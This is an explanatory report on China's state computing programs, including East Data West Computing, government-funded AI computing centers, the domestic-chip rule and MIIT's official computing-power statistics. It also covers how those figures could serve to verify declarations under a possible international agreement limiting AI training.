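# China's state computing programs and official computing-power statistics

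## What are China's state computing programs, and who runs them?

China's state computing programs are plans, subsidies and shared networks that the Chinese government uses to steer how data centers are built and used. The best known is East Data West Computing (东数西算), which the government launched in 2022 so that data centers in western regions, where renewable power is plentiful, could process data for the crowded eastern cities. Governments at several levels also subsidize computing centers for artificial intelligence (AI), give firms vouchers that cover part of their bill for rented computing, and support a national network to monitor and share the capacity of separate sites. The government also publishes a running total of the country's AI computing capacity. *我国智能算力规模达2592EFLOPS* (周 and 赵, 2026), a report for the state news agency Xinhua, gives the total at the end of September 2026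 as 2,592 EFLOPS, or about 2.6 × 10^21 arithmetic operations per second.

That total would matter to any international agreement that limited the training of very large AI systems, because such training takes large stocks of specialized chips. No such agreement is in force. If one were, China's statistics would be an obvious first check on what the country had reported. Their usefulness depends on what officials count, who owns the chips and which office holds the records.

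### Speed, precision and three kinds of computing power

FLOPS (floating-point operations per second) is the number of additions or multiplications of decimal numbers that a machine can do each second. One PFLOPS is 10^15 FLOPS, and one EFLOPS is 10^18. In the glossary of its *Action Plan for the High-Quality Development of Computing Power Infrastructure* (2023), the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) equates one EFLOPS with roughly five Tianhe-2A supercomputers, 500,000 mainstream server processors or 2 million laptops.

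A speed in FLOPS means little without the precision, which is the number of bits the machine uses for each number. FP64 uses 64 bits, FP32 uses 32 and FP16 uses 16. Shorter numbers are less exact but quicker to handle, so the same chip does more operations per second at lower precision. AI work tolerates this loss well. Hanso (2025), in *More Than Meets the AI*, a study for an Estonian defense institute, notes that FP16 suits AI tasks and that AI developers rarely use FP64. His table of regional capacity mixes precisions. It lists the Zhangjiakou cluster near Beijing at 22.8 EFLOPS in FP32 and the western region of Ningxia at 31 EFLOPS in FP16, so readers can't compare the two without converting one of the figures.

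Most AI computing runs on AI accelerators, chips such as Nvidia's H100 and Huawei's Ascend 910C that do many of an AI model's calculations at once. Developers use them for training and inference. Training creates a model by passing a huge amount of data through it and adjusting its internal numbers slightly at each step. Training a leading model occupies thousands of accelerators for weeks or months, and the chips must exchange results constantly, so developers usually keep them close together. Inference is the use of the finished model to answer requests. A handful of chips can serve one request, and a company can spread its requests over many sites. The same accelerators can often do either job, and the announcements of China's total computing power do not give separate figures for training and inference.

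Chinese officials divide computing power by type of machine. General computing power comes from the ordinary processors (CPUs) that run websites and business software. Supercomputing power comes from large scientific machines, which typically need high precision for simulations. Intelligent computing power comes from AI accelerators, and the 2,592 EFLOPS figure covers only this category. MIIT defined total computing power as the simple sum of the three in its 2023 glossary. *智能算力服务研究报告* (2026), a report on intelligent computing services from CAICT, the ministry's research institute, uses the same three categories. The ministry defines an intelligent computing center as a facility that combines CPUs with accelerators to supply the computing, data and algorithms for AI, including training and inference.

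### The agencies and the companies

The National Development and Reform Commission (NDRC), China's top economic planner, planned the regional hubs at the center of East Data West Computing. The National Data Administration (NDA), which opened in 2023, has since taken over much of the coordination. Hanso describes the NDA's task as building data infrastructure and organizing the sharing and use of data.

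The Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) regulates the telecommunications industry. It sets capacity targets, monitors data centers and announces the national total. The head of its information and communications bureau gave the September 2026 figure at a press conference. That month the ministry also said it had achieved coordinated monitoring of computing power nationwide, according to China Daily's *Nation's smart computing scale surges* (2026). MIIT's research institute, the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), supplies much of the analysis. At the conference where the ministry announced the coordinated monitoring, CAICT's chief engineer, He Baohong, said policy attention had moved from building facilities to whether people can find, schedule and use their computing power.

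These bodies do not form a single chain of command. Six central bodies, including the central bank and the education ministry but not the NDRC, issued the 2023 action plan. A later plan for connecting computing centers, *算力互联互通行动计划*, cites as its basis both the 2023 action plan and a separate 2023 document on East Data West Computing from the NDRC's side. An outsider looking for the authoritative record of a data center would therefore have at least two places to ask.

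Provincial and city governments do much of the practical work. In the Yangtze River Delta, Guizhou, Gansu and Ningxia, provincial officials head the groups that oversee hub construction. In DigiChina's collection of expert comments, *Technology in China's 15th Five-Year Plan* (2026), Kendra Schaefer of the consultancy Trivium China says local governments raced to build data centers to meet regional and national targets, often without regard for grid capacity or demand. She reads the new national plan's call for "orderly construction" as the central government reasserting its authority over where capacity goes.

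State-owned and private companies run the data centers. China Mobile, China Telecom and China Unicom, the three state-owned telecom carriers, run both data centers and the lines between them. China Daily reports that China Mobile alone has contracted for more than 7 gigawatts of AI data centers. The State-owned Assets Supervision and Administration Commission, which oversees centrally owned firms, has encouraged this work. China Daily's *AI sector urged to better serve overall development* (2026) reports that officials at a February meeting urged those firms to act as key providers of intelligent computing. Private firms such as Alibaba, Tencent, Huawei and ByteDance also build and run large data centers, some of them inside the official hubs.

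### Four instruments

East Data West Computing has eight hub nodes, which are regions the government has picked for national data-center construction, and they contain ten data-center clusters. Four hubs center on large cities: Beijing with neighboring Tianjin and Hebei, the Yangtze River Delta around Shanghai, the Greater Bay Area around Guangzhou and Hong Kong, and Chengdu with Chongqing. The other four are Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Gansu and Ningxia. Despite the project's name, several hubs are in the rich east. In 2023 MIIT directed the big-city hubs to build in step with regional development strategies, and the other four to also make better use of their facilities.

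The second instrument is government-funded intelligent computing centers. The 2023 plan set a target of 50 by 2025, up from 30 in 2023, and encouraged support through state investment funds, loans and guarantees. Hanso cites a count of 60 centers already in 2023, so the label evidently covers different buildings in different documents.

Local governments use compute vouchers to subsidize demand, paying part of what eligible firms spend on rented computing. Hohhot, the capital of Inner Mongolia, budgets 50 million yuan a year for these vouchers and another 20 million for vouchers toward the use of AI models, according to 廉 (2026). Both amounts come from a yearly fund of 128 million yuan for the city's computing and AI industries.

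The national computing network is meant to connect the separate sites. In *织就算力一张网* (2026), Gao Wen, director of the state-backed Pengcheng Laboratory in Shenzhen, defines it as a system in which high-speed links connect data centers, supercomputing centers and intelligent computing centers across the country, and users draw on them as needed. Until recently, regions mostly built their own capacity, which left what the same article calls "islands" with different technical standards. The interconnection plan calls for national, regional and industry platforms by 2026 and standardized links among most public computing resources by 2028. "Public" here includes capacity that leading companies offer to outside customers.

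### From the hub plan to the 2030 targets

The idea of East Data West Computing appeared in NDRC material in March 2020, and a pilot followed in Lanzhou, Gansu, that September. In May 2021 the NDRC set out its implementation plan for the hubs. The full project began on 17 February 2022 with a notice to start construction at all eight hubs. By June 2024 direct investment in the hubs had passed 43.5 billion yuan, according to the NDA's director, whom Hanso cites.

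MIIT's action plan followed in October 2023. Its main target was more than 300 EFLOPS of computing power of all three kinds by 2025, with intelligent computing power making up 35%, or about 105 EFLOPS. The ministry now gives a figure of 1,590 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power for 2025, about fifteen times as much, but the two figures may not be comparable. The 300 EFLOPS target is in FP32, according to Hanso, while the ministry gives no precision for the newer figure, and the same chips would score higher at a lower precision.

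Xinhua's *China builds national computing network as key pillar of new infrastructure* (2026) reports that in April 2026 China's leadership named the computing network as one of six national infrastructure networks, alongside water, power grids, telecommunications, urban pipelines and logistics. In September, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT) issued its 2026-2030 plan for the information and communications industry, *信息通信行业发展“十五五”规划* (2026). The plan's table of indicators sets a target of 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power in 2030, up from 1,590 in 2025, but doesn't state the numerical precision used for the target.

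A rise of that size requires growth of about 44% a year. The ministry reported 146% growth for the year to September 2026, so the target looks modest unless chip supply tightens or officials change how they count. The same plan includes clusters of 10,000, 100,000 and more accelerators and greater use of Chinese-made chips. TechNode's *China targets 9,800 EFLOPS of intelligent computing capacity by 2030* (2026) reports that 52 facilities already have more than 10,000 accelerators.

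The 3.8 trillion yuan investment target in MIIT's plan is a five-year total for information infrastructure, including mobile base stations and fiber as well as computing. It includes spending by telecom carriers and larger internet companies, so it is not a government budget for AI. The target is only 0.1 trillion yuan above the total for 2021-2025.

Two other investment figures have been reported, but they shouldn't be added to MIIT's or to each other. An NDRC spokesperson said in July 2026 that computing networks would draw 4 trillion yuan of new direct investment over the same five years, according to Xinhua's *China's computing power networks to see 4 trln yuan* (2026). That is more than MIIT's figure for all information infrastructure, so the two agencies must be counting different investors or different assets. Bloomberg Law's *China Preps $295 Billion Plan to Fund Nationwide AI Buildout*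 (2026) cited unnamed sources describing a draft plan for about 2 trillion yuan of data centers, most of them operated by state firms.

### State-directed capacity and state-owned capacity

State-owned capacity belongs to a government body or a state enterprise. State-directed capacity is broader and includes any data center whose location, funding or use the government shapes, whoever owns the chips. The national total is broader still, because MIIT's definition of computing power refers to data-center servers regardless of ownership. The total therefore includes the chips of private cloud firms that may have received no subsidy.

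Private investment is large. *算力网系统远比想象复杂* (杨, 2026) reports that Tencent's capital spending came to 79.2 billion yuan in 2025 and would have been higher had the company been able to buy more chips. Not all of that went into computing, but it is well above the direct investment that all eight hubs together had drawn by mid-2024. Xinhua reports that 20 of China's 30 leading private computing companies are in Inner Mongolia, with combined investment of more than 200 billion yuan. The NDRC's spokesperson said that computing "relies mainly on enterprise investment."

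Enterprise investment can come from state-owned companies as well as private ones. The 2023 action plan aims to attract "social capital" (社会资本), which its American translators explain in a note as any funding from outside government budgets, including investment by state-owned companies and state banks. The announcements of the national total don't break it down by owner, and the breakdown can't be inferred from official language about investment.

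An agreement on AI training would presumably hold China responsible for all computing on its territory, including private clusters. But who owns a cluster would still affect which records the government already had. The government owns the state carriers and can ask them for an inventory, but for private cloud firms it depends on reporting rules and on whatever the firms have connected to the national monitoring system.

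### What a declaration would be

The official total measures operations per second, but an agreement would more likely limit the total number of operations used to train one model. That number is the rated speed of the chips multiplied by the running time and by the share of rated speed that they actually reach. For example, chips rated at 26 EFLOPS, about 1% of the September 2026 total, running for 100 days at 40% of rated speed would perform 26 × 10^18 × 0.4 × 8.64 × 10^6 operations, or about 9 × 10^25. China's total grew by some 400 EFLOPS between June and September 2026 alone, so that many chips would be very hard to detect in the national figure.

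A declaration is a state's formal statement, under an agreement, of its AI computing sites, chips or training runs. Inspectors could check these declarations much as they do under the Chemical Weapons Convention, whose members declare their stocks and facilities. They could add up the capacity at every declared site and compare the sum with the official national total. A large shortfall would suggest that sites were missing from the list, provided that the national total was sound and both figures used the same numerical precision. A match would be weaker evidence that the list was complete, since the same government would have produced both numbers.

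An undeclared training run is one that exceeds the agreed limit and that a state does not report. The state might carry it out at a site it left off the list, or at a listed site while describing it as ordinary commercial work. A complete inventory of chips would help expose an unlisted site, but inspectors could find mislabeled work only from records of how the chips were used.

MIIT compiles China's published figures for industrial policy and announces them as a single national number, without listing the sites or chips behind it. The figures are not declarations in this sense, so a company that leaves a cluster out of its returns may be breaking a domestic reporting rule, but it does not put China in breach of any international commitment on AI training.

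## Has East Data West Computing moved computing west?

The program has only partly moved computing west. Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Gansu have built large amounts of AI computing capacity, much of it since the start of 2025, but the available figures suggest that most of China's capacity is still in the east. Official announcements give the share of capacity inside the eight hub nodes rather than an east-west split. Four of the hubs center on big cities, so a data center just outside Beijing counts toward that share as much as one in rural Gansu.

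### Two kinds of hub

The NDRC's 2021 implementation plan gives the two groups of hubs different work. The four big-city hubs have many users, so they are to coordinate data centers across the cities and surrounding areas and make room for more. The four western hubs have renewable energy and suitable climates, so they are to take jobs that can wait, such as background processing, offline analysis and backup storage. Other provinces are to build on a moderate scale for local needs, and the NDRC kept the option of adding hubs later. Sixth Tone, a Shanghai-based news site, notes that the government announced the western group first, in late 2021.

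The plan predates the boom in large language models and doesn't mention training them, though it lists AI inference among the jobs that need a quick response. Training fits the western role better. Zhang Xianghong, who heads a national working group on data infrastructure standards, compares remote surgery to an ambulance in an emergency lane and says that large-model training can wait in line (Wang and Wu, 2026, *China steps up efforts to build integrated nationwide computing power network*).

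The economic case for moving computing west rests on land, power and climate. In 2022 the east had 80% of China's computing while the west had 70% of the country's renewable energy, according to *“Eastern Data, Western Compute” is Fake*, an article by Irene and Nick in the newsletter ChinaTalk. Land is also cheaper in the west, and data centers there need less electricity for cooling because the air is cool. The NDRC also hoped that sending data west would attract capital, skilled workers and industry.

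Within each hub, large data centers are supposed to go into clusters, districts set aside for them. The 2021 plan initially allowed up to two clusters in each big-city hub and one in each of the others. Six of the resulting ten are in the big-city hubs. Sinocities' *How is China's "Eastern Data Western Compute"(东数西算) developing?*, a progress report from 2024, places them at Zhangjiakou near Beijing, in a development zone west of Shanghai, at Wuhu in Anhui, at Shaoguan north of Guangzhou, in Chengdu's Tianfu New Area and in Chongqing. The other four are Gui'an in Guizhou, Horinger near Hohhot in Inner Mongolia, Qingyang in Gansu and Zhongwei in Ningxia.

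Chinese authorities influence where data centers are built mainly by allocating energy quotas to large projects. The 2021 plan offers qualifying data centers inside a cluster help with quotas. A firmer national plan, *数据中心绿色低碳发展专项行动计划* (2024), directs new large data centers to the clusters first and supports moving less urgent computing to the western hubs. It also sets a goal for the hub regions to supply more than 60% of the country's new computing power by the end of 2025. Some hub regions are in the east, so the goal could be met without building in the west.

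### Targets for occupancy, energy and delay

The project's target for rack occupancy is 65%. An official glossary defines occupancy as racks in use divided by total racks, so a rack of idle servers counts as occupied. The 2024 plan set a lower national target of 60% by the end of 2025. It also told cities not to plan new clusters or large data centers if their existing sites had been open for more than a year and were less than half occupied overall.

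The usual measure of energy efficiency is power usage effectiveness (PUE), the total electricity a data center uses divided by the amount that reaches the computing equipment. A PUE of 1.5 means cooling and other overheads add 50% to the electricity the computing equipment uses. The 2024 plan called for a national average below 1.5 by the end of 2025. By then the average for the largest facilities was 1.34, according to Global Times' *China ranks second globally in intelligent computing power* (2026).

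The target for one-way network delay is 20 milliseconds for data centers in the clusters and 10 milliseconds for those inside cities. Light travels about 200 km through optical fiber in a millisecond, so 20 milliseconds allows for about 4,000 km of cable, or less once delays in network equipment are counted. That is enough to reach Shanghai from any of the western hubs. *算得快更要用得好* (2025), a news report on findings released at a national computing conference, gives a delay of no more than 20 milliseconds between hubs and no more than 5 milliseconds from a cluster to nearby major cities. Getting separate centers to work together over such links is a harder problem than the delay alone.

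The target has been met, but many eastern companies were still reluctant to send their work west because of the delay, according to a March 2026 report that Irene and Nick cite from Communications Weekly, a newspaper under MIIT.

### What the investment figures cover

When Liu Liehong, the NDA's head, announced that direct investment in the hubs had reached 43.5 billion yuan by June 2024, he also said that the hubs had driven more than 200 billion yuan of total investment and that the number of racks had passed 1.95 million, according to Xinhua's *China invests over $6.1b in major computing hubs* (2024). The article doesn't explain how "direct" investment differs from "driven" investment.

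Dividing the direct figure by the number of racks gives about 22,000 yuan ($3,100) per rack. One advanced AI accelerator costs several times that. The estimate is rough because companies installed some of the racks before the project began, but the direct figure can hardly include much of the computing hardware.

The Sinocities progress report used news reports and government notices up to May 2024 to count 239.9 billion yuan in planned and completed data-center projects in the hubs. The NDRC's estimate for the whole project was 400 to 500 billion yuan. The Sinocities total is close to Liu's larger figure, which therefore probably also includes the companies' own spending. China Mobile and China Telecom were the largest operators by investment, followed by Huawei, while Tencent and Alibaba were minor investors in the hubs. The report could not establish how much local governments had given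 in tax breaks and cheap land.

Spending has since accelerated. According to China Daily (2026), Guizhou alone invested more than 22 billion yuan in computing facilities in 2025, half the direct investment reported for all eight hubs up to mid-2024. According to 廉, Hohhot plans 90 information-technology projects in 2026 worth 200 billion yuan in total, although not all of them are data centers.

### More than 80% in the hubs

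At the end of March 2026, China had 1,880 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power at FP16, and more than 80% of it was in the eight hubs, according to CGTN (2026), the state broadcaster's international channel. Guo Mingjun of the State Information Center, an institute under the NDRC, cites the share as a sign that computing is becoming more concentrated. This is a weaker claim than saying that computing has moved west.

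Three of the hubs surround Beijing, Shanghai and the Guangdong cities, which are the places the project was supposed to relieve. A fourth, Chengdu-Chongqing, is in the west, but its two cities have more than 50 million people and plenty of demand of their own. The announcements also don't define the hubs' boundaries. If officials count whole provinces, the hubs take in 14 of mainland China's 31 provincial-level regions, including most of the richest. A high share would then be likely even if no company had changed its plans.

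The hubs' share of national intelligent computing power hasn't changed much either. In August 2025 Liu put the hubs' capacity at 620 EFLOPS (China Daily, 2025) and the country's at 780 EFLOPS (Xinhua, *China's intelligent computing capacity ranks second globally*, 2025), a share of 79%. The share was still close to 80% in March 2026, although the national total had more than doubled. A change in precision may account for some of that increase.

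CAICT's ranking of provinces gives a better idea of where the capacity is. Irene and Nick reproduce the top ten for 2025, in order: Hebei, Guangdong, Jiangsu, Guizhou, Inner Mongolia, Shanghai, Zhejiang, Beijing, Shanxi and Shandong. Seven are in the east. Guizhou and Inner Mongolia are the only western entries, and the hubs Gansu and Ningxia don't appear. Their version gives no amounts, so Hebei's capacity could be slightly larger than Guizhou's or several times as large.

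Irene and Nick conclude that the project has mostly pushed data centers from big cities to cheaper land nearby, as happens in other countries. Sinocities' *Mapping China's inland data centers* supports this conclusion, showing Tencent and the data-center company Chindata in Huailai, a Hebei county on the border with Beijing. In 2016, six years before the national project began, Alibaba opened its site in Zhangbei, farther north in the same cluster. Shanxi is in the top ten although it isn't a hub, and Chindata, which earns most of its revenue from ByteDance, built a very large site there near Datong. Private companies evidently wanted cheap power within reach of Beijing, whether or not the location was a designated hub.

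Their other claim, that the western centers are few and built to serve the inference needs of a thinly populated region, is weaker. Guizhou ranks fourth with fewer than 40 million people, less than a third of Guangdong's population, so its centers must serve customers elsewhere. 廉 reports that processing Beijing's data has become routine in Hohhot. The word "fake" also fits the slogan better than the 2021 plan, which provided for growth in the east from the start. Irene and Nick acknowledge that the project was meant to add to the existing geography of China's digital economy.

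### How much does cheap electricity matter?

The NDRC justified the project partly by saying that electricity can make up 70% of a data center's operating costs. Irene and Nick respond with an estimate by their colleague Aqib Zakaria that electricity makes up about 5% of the total three-year cost of a 400-megawatt AI facility. The two percentages aren't directly comparable because operating costs exclude the building and the chips, which make up most of the total cost of an AI data center.

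Electricity can make up 70% of a site's operating costs but only 5% of its total cost. For example, if a site costs 100 million yuan over three years, including 5 million for electricity, its operating costs would be about 7 million, and construction and chips would account for the other 93 million. Halving the price of power would then cut operating costs by 35% but the total by only 2.5%. Discounts of that size may be available. *China's AI compute centers*, a briefing by the consultancy Sinolytics, reports that Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia subsidize up to 50% of the electricity of large facilities that use Chinese chips.

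The case for moving computing west was stronger when the government made it. A China Mobile planning manager told Beijing Review (2022) that electricity was more than half of a data center's total cost, including construction. That is believable for a site full of ordinary servers and storage, especially if customers supply their own machines, but not for one filled with expensive accelerators.

Zakaria's estimate weakens the argument from price, but electricity would be a larger share of the cost over a period longer than three years, or with cheaper chips that use more power for the same work. The estimate also doesn't account for whether power is available. A company that can't get a grid connection or an energy quota near Shanghai can't build there at any price, and the clusters offer quotas.

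Skilled workers are scarcer in the west. A 2021 industry report that Irene and Nick cite found that 87.5% of data-center workers were in north, east and south China. The usual Chinese definition of north China includes Inner Mongolia, which has one of the western hubs, so the figure may understate the west's share. But 廉 writes that Hohhot, Inner Mongolia's capital, trails the leading eastern cities in top AI specialists, despite having trained more than 20,000 people for the computing industry.

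### Growth in Guizhou, Inner Mongolia and Gansu

The best evidence that the project has moved computing west comes from totals published by three western places: Guizhou, Qingyang and Hohhot. Guizhou's computing power nearly tripled in 2025. *Gansu to speed up data cluster projects* (Hu and Ma, 2026) reports that Qingyang passed 100 EFLOPS by the end of that year. The table compares the three with Jiangsu, a rich coastal province whose figures come from the provincial government's *Jiangsu’s Computing Power Ranks at the Forefront Nationwide* (2026).

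| Place | Computing power around the end of 2025 (EFLOPS) | Intelligent share | Goal for 2026 (EFLOPS) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guizhou | over 150 | over 90% | 190 |
| Hohhot, Inner Mongolia | over 125 | 96% | over 400 |
| Qingyang, Gansu | over 100 | all (other types not counted) | over 150 |
| Jiangsu | 88 | 74% | no figure |

These numbers don't fit well with CAICT's ranking. CAICT puts Jiangsu third and Guizhou fourth, but Guizhou's own total is far higher than Jiangsu's. Qingyang, a single city in Gansu, also has a higher total than Jiangsu, yet Gansu isn't in the top ten. The ranking may use data from before computing surged in the west, in which case it already understates the west's share. Local governments may also measure at different precisions, since none of these four figures is given with one. Either way, Irene and Nick's best evidence is less secure than it looks.

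Some of the western growth is certainly in AI hardware. Hohhot has clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators, including one run by Volcano Engine, ByteDance's cloud business. It also has clusters of Chinese chips from Huawei and Enflame. The city's electricity is among the cheapest in China, and 廉 puts the renewable share above 86%.

Communications Weekly, however, found that some western hubs still consist mainly of general-purpose computing, and Sinolytics says that many western sites focus on ordinary computing and storage. A province can have mostly ordinary servers and still report that 90% of its computing power is intelligent, because an accelerator does far more operations per second than an ordinary processor. At MIIT's rate of 500,000 server processors per EFLOPS, the remaining tenth of Guizhou's total could still represent several million processors.

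Taken at face value, the local totals give the three western places about 355 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power around the end of 2025, or 22% of the national 1,590. The rest of the west, including Ningxia, Chengdu-Chongqing and the other Inner Mongolian sites, would add to that. If the east had 80% of all computing in 2022, these figures would fit a modest shift westward. But the 2022 figure covers every type of computing, not just intelligent computing. And if the local totals use FP32 while the national one uses FP16, the true western share is considerably higher.

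The three places' goals for 2026 don't imply a much faster shift. They add up to about 740 EFLOPS. The national total was 2,592 EFLOPS in September and will be close to 3,000 by the end of the year if it keeps growing at its summer pace, so the three places would have about a quarter of it. More than half of their planned increase depends on Hohhot tripling its capacity in a year, and some of the centers that western cities have already built are [largely idle](#).

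### What an outsider can locate

Less information is published about individual hubs than about the hubs as a group. Officials announce the group's share of the national total. *国家“东数西算”枢纽节点绿色算力指数研究报告*, a 2024 study on Tsinghua University's website, scores individual hubs on an index that combines 19 indicators of green computing, using weights that experts chose. Readers can use the scores to rank hubs, but not to work out how many chips each hub has.

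Local officials release figures for clusters and provinces when they choose to. Gansu's governor reported Qingyang's expected total in a speech to the provincial congress, and Jiangsu reports its computing power and a count of 284 data centers. The central government has more detailed data, because its monitoring platform covers all ten clusters and showed live information on 1,129 facilities nationwide by the end of 2025, but public announcements about the platform give only national totals.

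It is easier to locate individual data centers than to find out what they contain. Sinocities identified the county and operator of many of them from press reports and company announcements, and its data is in Harvard Dataverse. Shanghai has published more detailed lists of approved projects. The list from the Shanghai Municipal Commission of Economy and Informatization (2023) gives each project's company, address, number of racks and design power, and the commission's 2021 list has the same fields. One entry is a data center for the operator GDS at 699 Puxing Road, with 3,000 racks and a design power of 18 megawatts.

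A server with eight H100s draws about 10 kilowatts, so the building's 18 megawatts could run at most roughly 14,000 H100s, rated at about 14 EFLOPS in FP16. But the design allows only 6 kilowatts per rack, less than one such server needs, which suggests that the company planned for ordinary servers, though it could have refitted the building since. The list records approved plans, so an outsider would need satellite images or a visit to confirm that the company built the site at all.

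Regional totals can mislead about location too. Chongqing aims to have 100 EFLOPS of intelligent computing power available for allocation by 2027, according to *重庆市建设新型能源算力枢纽实施方案* (2026). The plan relies partly on a "Chongqing (Xinjiang) computing base" with clusters of 10,000 or more accelerators. Xinjiang isn't a hub, and the plan doesn't make clear which region's total will include them. Inspectors comparing a declaration with regional statistics could find the same cluster counted in both regions' totals or in neither.

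## Who pays for the AI computing centers, and are they used?

Large technology companies and the state-owned telecom carriers appear to pay for most of China's AI computing. Local governments pay for less, but most reports of idle chips are about their centers. The official utilization rate, 71.4% for June 2026, is the share of racks in use, so it is consistent with those reports. Published estimates of chip utilization are mostly between 20% and 40%.

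### How a city gets a computing center

A city usually builds an AI computing center through a company it owns, which Chinese sources call a state-capital platform (国资平台). The company raises the money and puts the project out to tender. A supplier provides the servers, and an operator finds customers and keeps the machines running, though one firm may do both jobs. CAICT's *人工智能算力基础设施赋能研究报告* (2025), a study of AI computing facilities, describes several such arrangements. Wenzhou's municipal data company opened the center there. Chongqing's AI innovation center runs on Huawei's Ascend chips, and Baidu supplies hardware and software as a package for the facilities it builds in cities such as Shenyang and Yancheng.

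Part of the money can come from an industrial guidance fund, a pool of government capital for investing in favored industries. Jiujiang, a city in Jiangxi province, has a 2 billion yuan fund that had paid out 1.085 billion by June 2026, mainly for power and computing facilities, according to an article by 张 and 徐 (2026) on the National Bureau of Statistics' website. The city also subsidizes computing and electricity. Elsewhere, support goes to customers. Sixth Tone mentions a new center in Zhengzhou that reportedly gave local technology firms free compute vouchers.

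Some tenders now cover operation as well as construction. Dezhou, in Shandong, sought a contractor in 2024 for a center worth about 200 million yuan. According to ChinaTalk, the contractor must design, build and equip the center, operate it for at least five years and bring in a minimum amount of computing revenue each year. This moves the risk of idle machines from the city to the contractor, at least while the contractor stays solvent. An executive at the cloud-software company ZStack said that local governments had previously been satisfied once a center was built.

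Wuhan's AI computing center, which opened in May 2021, has a capacity of 400 PFLOPS, roughly that of 400 H100s and about 0.015% of the national total for September 2026. CAICT credits the center with attracting more than 400 companies and helping to develop over 300 applications, but doesn't report how heavily its chips are used. It does report that Ningbo's center, open since January 2023, has a use rate above 80%, and that a center in Lichuan, a county-level city in Hubei, had a "fill rate" above 80% within three months of starting a new AI service in 2025. CAICT doesn't define either rate, and it presents these centers as success stories, so the average center is probably less busy.

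Private firms help run some state facilities. At the National Supercomputing Center in Wuxi, more than ten firms match customers with capacity and allocate computing time, according to 央视新闻's *1556万架标准机架、智能算力规模全球第二 一批算力项目迎来新进展* (2026). CAICT found that operators usually rent out capacity by the server-month for large training jobs and by the card-hour (one accelerator for one hour) for smaller ones. Their invoices and job logs would therefore show who used the chips and for how long, information that the city's investment records would lack.

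### The domestic-chip rule

Any data center that receives government support must now use only Chinese chips, and projects already under way must replace their foreign ones, according to Sinolytics. The government had already been pushing in this direction. In 2024 the NDRC stopped approving energy quotas for new data centers, but might make an exception for a site in one of the eight hubs that used Huawei chips, ChinaTalk reports. That year China Mobile sought more than 9,200 Ascend servers, enough to hold at least 36,000 accelerators. Chinese suppliers' share of the accelerator market rose from 15% in 2023 to 30% in 2024, according to CAICT, citing the research firm IDC.

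The rule may have made it harder for cities to find customers. Most AI developers write their software for Nvidia chips and need time and money to adapt it to other chips. In late 2024 the business magazine Caijing described Chinese AI chips as "usable" but not yet "good to use". It found that clusters run by state carriers and local governments were the most idle, partly because they had bought Chinese chips.

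Huawei's position has improved since then. 郭 (2026), a researcher at the Shanghai Academy of Social Sciences, writes in the commentary *让500座智算中心“好用又赚钱”* that centers with Nvidia chips or Huawei's Ascend chips now run at close to full load, while most of those with lesser-known brands stand idle. A city that can't buy Nvidia chips under the rule and can't get enough chips from Huawei may end up with hardware that few customers have software for.

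### Who spends the most

Caijing estimated 2024 spending by the three main groups of builders, and ChinaTalk summarized the results in English.

| Group | Amount in 2024 (billion yuan) | What the amount covers |
|---|---|---|
| Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu | over 130 | All capital spending, projected from the first half |
| China Mobile and China Telecom | 84.5 | Planned investment in computing |
| Local governments and state firms | at least 27.5 | 30 tenders up to mid-October |

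The amounts are not strictly comparable. The technology companies' total includes spending on things other than computing, but leaves out Huawei and ByteDance, which don't publish accounts as listed companies do. The carriers' total leaves out China Unicom because it didn't disclose a figure.

The local-government figure is the least reliable. *全国500座智算中心* (赛格大道, 2026), a business-blog article, reports 458 AI-center tenders in 2024, about fifteen times as many as Caijing found. At the average size in Caijing's sample, they would have been worth about 420 billion yuan, nearly twice the other two groups' combined spending. Most were probably much smaller, and a tender doesn't always lead to a building. Even so, local governments may have spent several times Caijing's figure.

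Announced project values don't show who is paying for the centers or how much has been spent. *警惕算力泡沫* (科技四少, 2026), a blog article, counts 128 AI-center projects in the first quarter of 2025, with a combined value of more than 430 billion yuan. That is the full planned cost of projects that take years to build, and private investors may be funding some of them.

郭 gives shares of the computing market by type of operator, using a classification from CAICT. The three carriers have 28%, public cloud companies such as Alibaba 25%, and independent computing-service firms 22%. Local state platforms are the fourth category, so they would have the remaining 25%. These are market shares, not shares of spending or chips, and 郭 doesn't explain what they measure, but they suggest that local state platforms are a substantial minority of the industry.

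Spending was still rising in 2026. 钛媒体's *今年前7个月数据中心亿元中标大单超158个，呈现八大趋势* (2026) counted more than 158 data-center contracts above 100 million yuan in the first seven months. Their number and value were both up more than 18% from a year earlier. The count comes from public tenders, so it would miss much of what private companies buy directly.

State banks are also lending more. In September the Bank of China and partners including an insurer and a leasing company promised at least 300 billion yuan of financing over five years for the computing industry, including at least 100 major AI centers, according to 证券时报's *智算中心“满载”与“闲置”并存* (2026). Borrowers will have to repay much of this from rental income, so idle chips could become a problem for the banks as well as the cities.

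### From 60 centers to more than 500

Counts of AI computing centers for 2023 range from 30, according to MIIT, to 60, a figure Hanso cites. Science and Technology Daily, a state-run newspaper cited by Irene and Nick, reported that nearly 150 were operating by late 2024 and nearly 400 more were under construction or planned. 赛格大道 reports that the NDA put the number in use at more than 500 in June 2026, with nearly 400 others under construction or planned.

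The last two counts probably used different definitions, with the NDA including more types of facility, such as centers belonging to carriers and cloud companies. If the definitions were the same, more than 350 centers would have opened in about a year and a half, which is nearly everything that was under construction or planned in late 2024. 郭 writes that a center usually takes two to three years to build, so many projects still at the planning stage in 2024 could hardly have opened by June 2026.

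Reports from 2025 also use the number 500, but with a different meaning. MIT Technology Review reported that local governments, state-backed firms and property speculators had launched more than 500 projects in 2023 and 2024, of which over 150 were operating, according to EMARKETER's *From boom to bust*. That total is consistent with Science and Technology Daily's count, since it combines working centers with those still under construction or only planned.

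None of these counts is a good guide to capacity, because the centers vary widely in size. 郭 describes centers with anywhere from fewer than 500 chips to more than 10,000. Five hundred centers the size of Wuhan's would provide 200 EFLOPS in total, less than a tenth of national capacity in June 2026. Most of the capacity must therefore be in much larger facilities, including the 52 with more than 10,000 accelerators each.

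### What the 71.4% rate measures

MIIT's official utilization rate of 71.4%, announced at a government press conference in July 2026, is almost certainly rack occupancy. Xinhua's *China's intelligent computing capacity reaches 2,185 EFLOPS* (2026) calls the figure the "overall utilization rate of computing facilities," while Xinhua's Chinese report by 周 and 唐 (2026), *我国智能算力规模达2185EFLOPS*, uses the term 上架率, or rack occupancy. Beijing's official glossary treats the two terms as synonyms, and although it comes from the city rather than the ministry, the term is the same.

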